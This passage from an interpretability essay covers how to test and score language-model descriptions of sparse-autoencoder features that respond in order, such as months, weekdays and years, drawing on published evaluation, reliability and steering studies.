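Hiding the names would prevent this. The researcher replaces the seven labels with random codes, such as K, R and B, shuffles the rows, and leaves out the activating texts, which would give the days away. The explainer receives only the overlaps and positions, and must determine whether the items form a line, a ring or neither, and in what order. Seven evenly spaced points may still suggest a week, but recognizing a week doesn't help the explainer work out which codes are adjacent. The researcher reveals the names after the explainer has given its answer, and the explainer then writes the description.

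A second version keeps the names but changes the data. If the researcher swaps the overlaps and positions of Tuesday and Friday, the correct ring becomes Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday, Sunday. An explainer that still reports the usual weekday order is relying on its training rather than the data. Nobody seems to have published either test for groups of features. Both reuse measurements the researcher already has and need only a few more calls to the explainer.

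## Scoring whether a description has the order right

Researchers usually score a description by giving it to a second language model, which uses it to predict the feature's behaviour. Whether a description with the right order can score higher than a category label depends on what the second model has to predict.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which the second model reads the description and a text, then predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

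Paulo and colleagues replaced the numbers with yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a judge reads five texts at a time and decides whether each one activates the feature. In fuzzing, each text has marked tokens, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

These judgements are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. All three scores correlate moderately well with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing. But the human raters only judged how well a description fitted each text, so their ratings don't cover order either.

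Only simulation tests predictions of the activation's size, but it also penalises mistakes unrelated to size. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which parts of each address activate the feature. A sweep avoids this problem by measuring the activation at the same position every time.

### Three descriptions of the January feature

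This example uses the version of the January feature that falls to zero in July, tested on the 12 month names and 12 other words that do not activate it. It compares the descriptions "month names", "month names, falling steadily from January to zero in December" and "month names, falling smoothly from January to zero in July and rising again to December". For detection, any predicted activation above zero counts as a yes.

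| Description | Detection | Simulation, half the tokens are months | Simulation, months are very rare | Correlation among months only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month names | 23 of 24 | 0.71 | 0.82 | none |
| Steady fall to December | 22 of 24 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Yearly wave | 24 of 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In detection, the label "month names" is wrong only about July. If the feature responded even slightly to July, the label would be right on all 24 tokens and tie with the yearly-wave label. Detection and fuzzing scores therefore depend on where the activation is zero, but not on how it varies elsewhere.

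Simulation does reward the correct curve. But "month names" also does well, because most of the variation is between months and other words. If months make up a share $q$ of the tokens, its correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1.5-q}}$$

which gives 0.71 at $q = 0.5$ and approaches 0.82 as months become rare. Among the months alone, the label predicts the same value every time, so it explains none of the variation. A simulation score of 0.82 could equally belong to a flat feature with noisy activations, for which "month names" is all there is to report.

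### Claims about all and only the matching texts

In practice, simulation can lose even this advantage because of how researchers choose the texts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the random ones rarely contain "2001", so the false description usually gets a perfect score.

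The January feature has the same problem. Its top five excerpts would all mention January. If one excerpt in 100 mentions a month, there is a 95% chance that none of the five random excerpts does. In that case, all three descriptions would score 1, including the one with the wrong order.

Huang and colleagues instead treated a description as a claim that the neuron responds to all matching strings and nothing else. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for other strings that activated the neuron.

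On average, only 64% of the strings matching the description activated the neuron (precision), and the description covered only 50% of the strings that did (recall), giving an F1 score of 0.56. The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description, at least among these high-scoring descriptions.

Some of the errors could reflect an ordered response. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not 2003. With only one sentence per value, we can't tell whether the day or year made the difference. The test counts each failure as an error and doesn't check whether the failures occur on neighboring days or years.

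The label "month names" would do well on this test for the January feature, with a precision of 11/12, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.96. The test is much better than simulation on ten excerpts at catching labels that are too broad or too narrow, but "month names" has neither problem.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for sensitivity to these two faults. They took a correct set of labels, removed half of them or added as many wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Ordinary correlation and F1 were among the five that passed both tests. Correlation on a mixture of top and random texts failed because adding wrong labels lowered it for only about 60% of neurons.

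A third check would keep the category and shuffle the predicted activations among its members. F1 would not change for a feature that responds to every member. Ordinary correlation would fall, but not very far. On the 24 tokens, a yearly wave whose values are randomly reassigned among the months still has a correlation of about 0.5 on average, and about 0.67 when months are rare.

### A score within the category

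The simplest remedy is to leave out the other words. Detection can separately establish that the feature responds to months, and a second score can test the description only on the differences between months.

Let $a(v)$ be the average activation for value $v$, as a share of the feature's peak, and let $p(v)$ be the activation that a reader predicts from the description. The description's squared error can be compared with the error of a category label:

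$$E_{\text{desc}} = \sum_v \big(a(v)-p(v)\big)^2, \qquad E_{\text{label}} = \sum_v \big(a(v)-\bar{a}\big)^2$$

$$\text{order score} = \frac{E_{\text{label}}-E_{\text{desc}}}{E_{\text{label}}+E_{\text{desc}}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average over the category, which is the best prediction from the label alone. A perfect description scores 1, one no better than the label scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the January feature, $E_{\text{label}}$ is 1.5. The yearly wave scores 1 and the steady fall scores −0.175, so a description that claims the wrong order scores lower than one that claims no order.

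Basing the order score on errors rather than a correlation matters for the description "winter months". If it predicts full activation from December to February and none in other months, its predictions correlate well with the real activations across the months (0.74). But its order score is −0.08 because it is badly wrong about March and November. This means its predictions are slightly worse than guessing the average activation for every month.

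The score also penalises descriptions that claim an order the feature doesn't have. For a flat feature, $E_{\text{label}}$ is close to zero, so any definite claim of a yearly wave scores close to −1. If half the features in a test set are flat and half follow the January curve, an explainer that always reports the January curve averages 0, the same as one that always writes "month names". An explainer that can tell the two kinds of feature apart averages 0.5. For nearly flat features, differences smaller than the noise should count as a tie, because the ratio of two tiny errors means little.

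Scoring must use sentences the explainer has not seen. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new texts, even though people confirmed that the texts were similar. If this happens in a sweep, the problem may be the feature rather than the description of its curve, so it helps to report how many of the new sentences activated the feature at all.

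The score also depends on the number of sentences. If the activation for a given month typically varies by 0.2 between templates, even a perfect description of the January feature will score only about 0.86 with four new templates, compared with about 0.97 with 20.

Some of the values should also be new to the explainer. If only April is missing, averaging March and May gives exactly the right answer, 0.5, without any knowledge that the year is a cycle. Hiding November and December is a better test because the explainer has to know that January comes next. This works well for a feature with the same curve but its peak in March, where the correct values for November and December are 0.25 and 0.50. Continuing the trend from September and October gives 0.13 and 0.20, while drawing a straight line from October to January gives 0.29 and 0.52.

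The same test is almost uninformative for the January feature, because the activation is already rising steeply in September and October. Continuing that trend gives 0.75 and 1.00 for the hidden values, close to the correct 0.75 and 0.93. The test should therefore hide values on both sides of the point where the list wraps around and include features with different peaks.

Descriptions in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts a response to question marks. It is just as unclear whether "month names, especially January" predicts a response to July. Huang and colleagues suggest using a more formal notation, such as a programming language. For a sweep, the explainer would only need to write a predicted activation for each value alongside its description. A second model then couldn't fill gaps in the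 description with its own knowledge of the calendar, though the explainer still could.

Another version of the test needs less compute and keeps the yes-or-no format. The judge reads the description and two sentences that differ only in the month, then chooses the one that should activate the feature more. Twelve months form 66 pairs, and the January feature activates differently on the two months in 61 of them. A judge given the yearly-wave description would get all 61 right, one given the steady-fall description would get 36, and one given only "month names" would have to guess. This test ignores the sizes of the differences, so a description with the right order but the wrong shape can still get a perfect score.

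### Scores that change with the pipeline

Small differences in any of these scores need care. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The first number in each pair is for the small model Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

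| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing different texts from the same collection was enough to make simulation scores unreliable. The average over all features barely moved, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. In both models, choices like these accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

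Reliability is also low when the features are all about equally good, and each test covered only 100 to 267 features with a single scoring model. Even so, a simulation score from one draw is poor evidence that one feature has a better description than another.

A sweep removes part of this problem, since every feature gets the same twelve months, but the choice of templates still depends partly on chance. Repeating the order score on a second set of templates takes little extra work, and researchers should ignore any difference between two explainers that disappears in the repeat.

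### Whether the model uses the differences

A description can have the order right even if the order makes no difference to the model's behavior. The model might use only the fact that a month is present, in which case the fall in activation from January to July would be a side effect of how it stores the calendar. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that a full account of a feature must either explain the size of its activation or show that the size is unimportant.

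That study tested the second possibility by allowing each unit in a model only two values, one low and one high, and measuring how much the model's performance on its task dropped. The drop was generally smaller in models with more non-zero weights. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained versions of sparse autoencoders and related networks whose features could only be 0 or 1. When they put these into a language model in place of the original computation, its predictions worsened more than they did with ordinary features.

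Activation sizes carry information that the model uses, at least on average, but it is less clear whether this information has an order. Quirke and colleagues suspected that it often has no simple interpretation. In their binary networks, some features were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense to a reader, perhaps because they encoded the information that activation sizes would otherwise carry.

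For a single feature, one can test the point directly by flattening it. The researcher sets the feature to its category average on every month, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the model's predictions change. Oikarinen and Weng used a more general form of this test, called ablation scoring, on their image networks. It replaces a neuron's activations with those predicted from a description. With the category average as the baseline, the score becomes

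$$1 - \frac{\sum |L_{\text{desc}} - L|}{\sum |L_{\text{label}} - L|}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error on a text, and $L_{\text{desc}}$ and $L_{\text{label}}$ are the errors when the activation comes from the description or from the category average. A score of 1 means the description can stand in for the real activations. If the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, flattening the feature made no difference, and the model doesn't use the grading in those texts. It might still do so in others, such as questions about how many months apart two dates are.

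Setting the feature to intermediate values is a more demanding test. In a sentence about July, one could raise the January feature from 0 to its peak in four equal steps and record the model's answer to "The next month is" at each step. If the feature's strength matters, the log odds of "February" should rise every time. If the answer instead stays the same until some threshold and then switches, the feature is acting as a category. The comparison should use log odds because probabilities follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying change is steady.

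This test is unlikely to produce the months in between. An activation of 0.5 occurs in both April and October, so that value alone doesn't distinguish them. Changing one feature also moves the model's state in a straight line, which cuts across an ideal circle instead of following its edge. Moving from January to April requires changing several features together, or the state as a whole.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with the whole state of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What is four months after January?" while they moved its state through 50 points along a curve fitted to the possible answers. The probability passed smoothly from each answer to its neighbour for weekdays, months, letters and ages. When they moved the state in a straight line, the probability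 jumped between non-adjacent answers.

This is good evidence that the order matters to the model's answers, but weaker evidence about how the model represents a month it has just read, because the intervention was at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues again found steps at layer 2 with the same kind of question about weekdays. They also cite work showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculation.

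Years are a better case for testing intermediate values because they provide many more of them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports an attempt to change the release year a model assigns to a song, film or book. For every target year from 1950 to 2020, the experiment added a corresponding vector at the end of the title and measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. Both the intervention's success and the best layer for it depended heavily on the target year, so testing only the two ends of a scale could be misleading.

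A single feature may have too little influence for any of this to show. Huang and colleagues illustrate their intervention test with an example about years, which would copy a neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" and check whether the answer becomes 2001. They ran tests of this kind on unit conversions, comparisons of numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. Autoencoder features can be just as weak. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the strength of features' association with a model's answers to the effect of changing those features. For the features with the strongest associations, the association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

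If changing the January feature has no effect, other features with similar curves may be making up for the change. The researcher can repeat the test on the whole group before concluding that the model doesn't use the grading.

Using a larger change to get a visible effect is risky. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied how much of a feature they added to a small Qwen model. The label of one feature described the model's disclaimers that it is an AI. With nothing added, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such disclaimers, and at the largest setting none did. At half that setting, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Another feature had a steady effect, while the effect of a third seemed to peak only because the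 text had broken down.

The largest of these changes was more than half the typical length of the model's whole internal state. The relevant values for a claim about a response curve are those the sweep produced, from the July activation to the January one. Changes of the same size in random directions are a useful control, but in these experiments they also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The feature's effect therefore has to differ in kind from the effect of random directions, not only from the untouched model's behavior.
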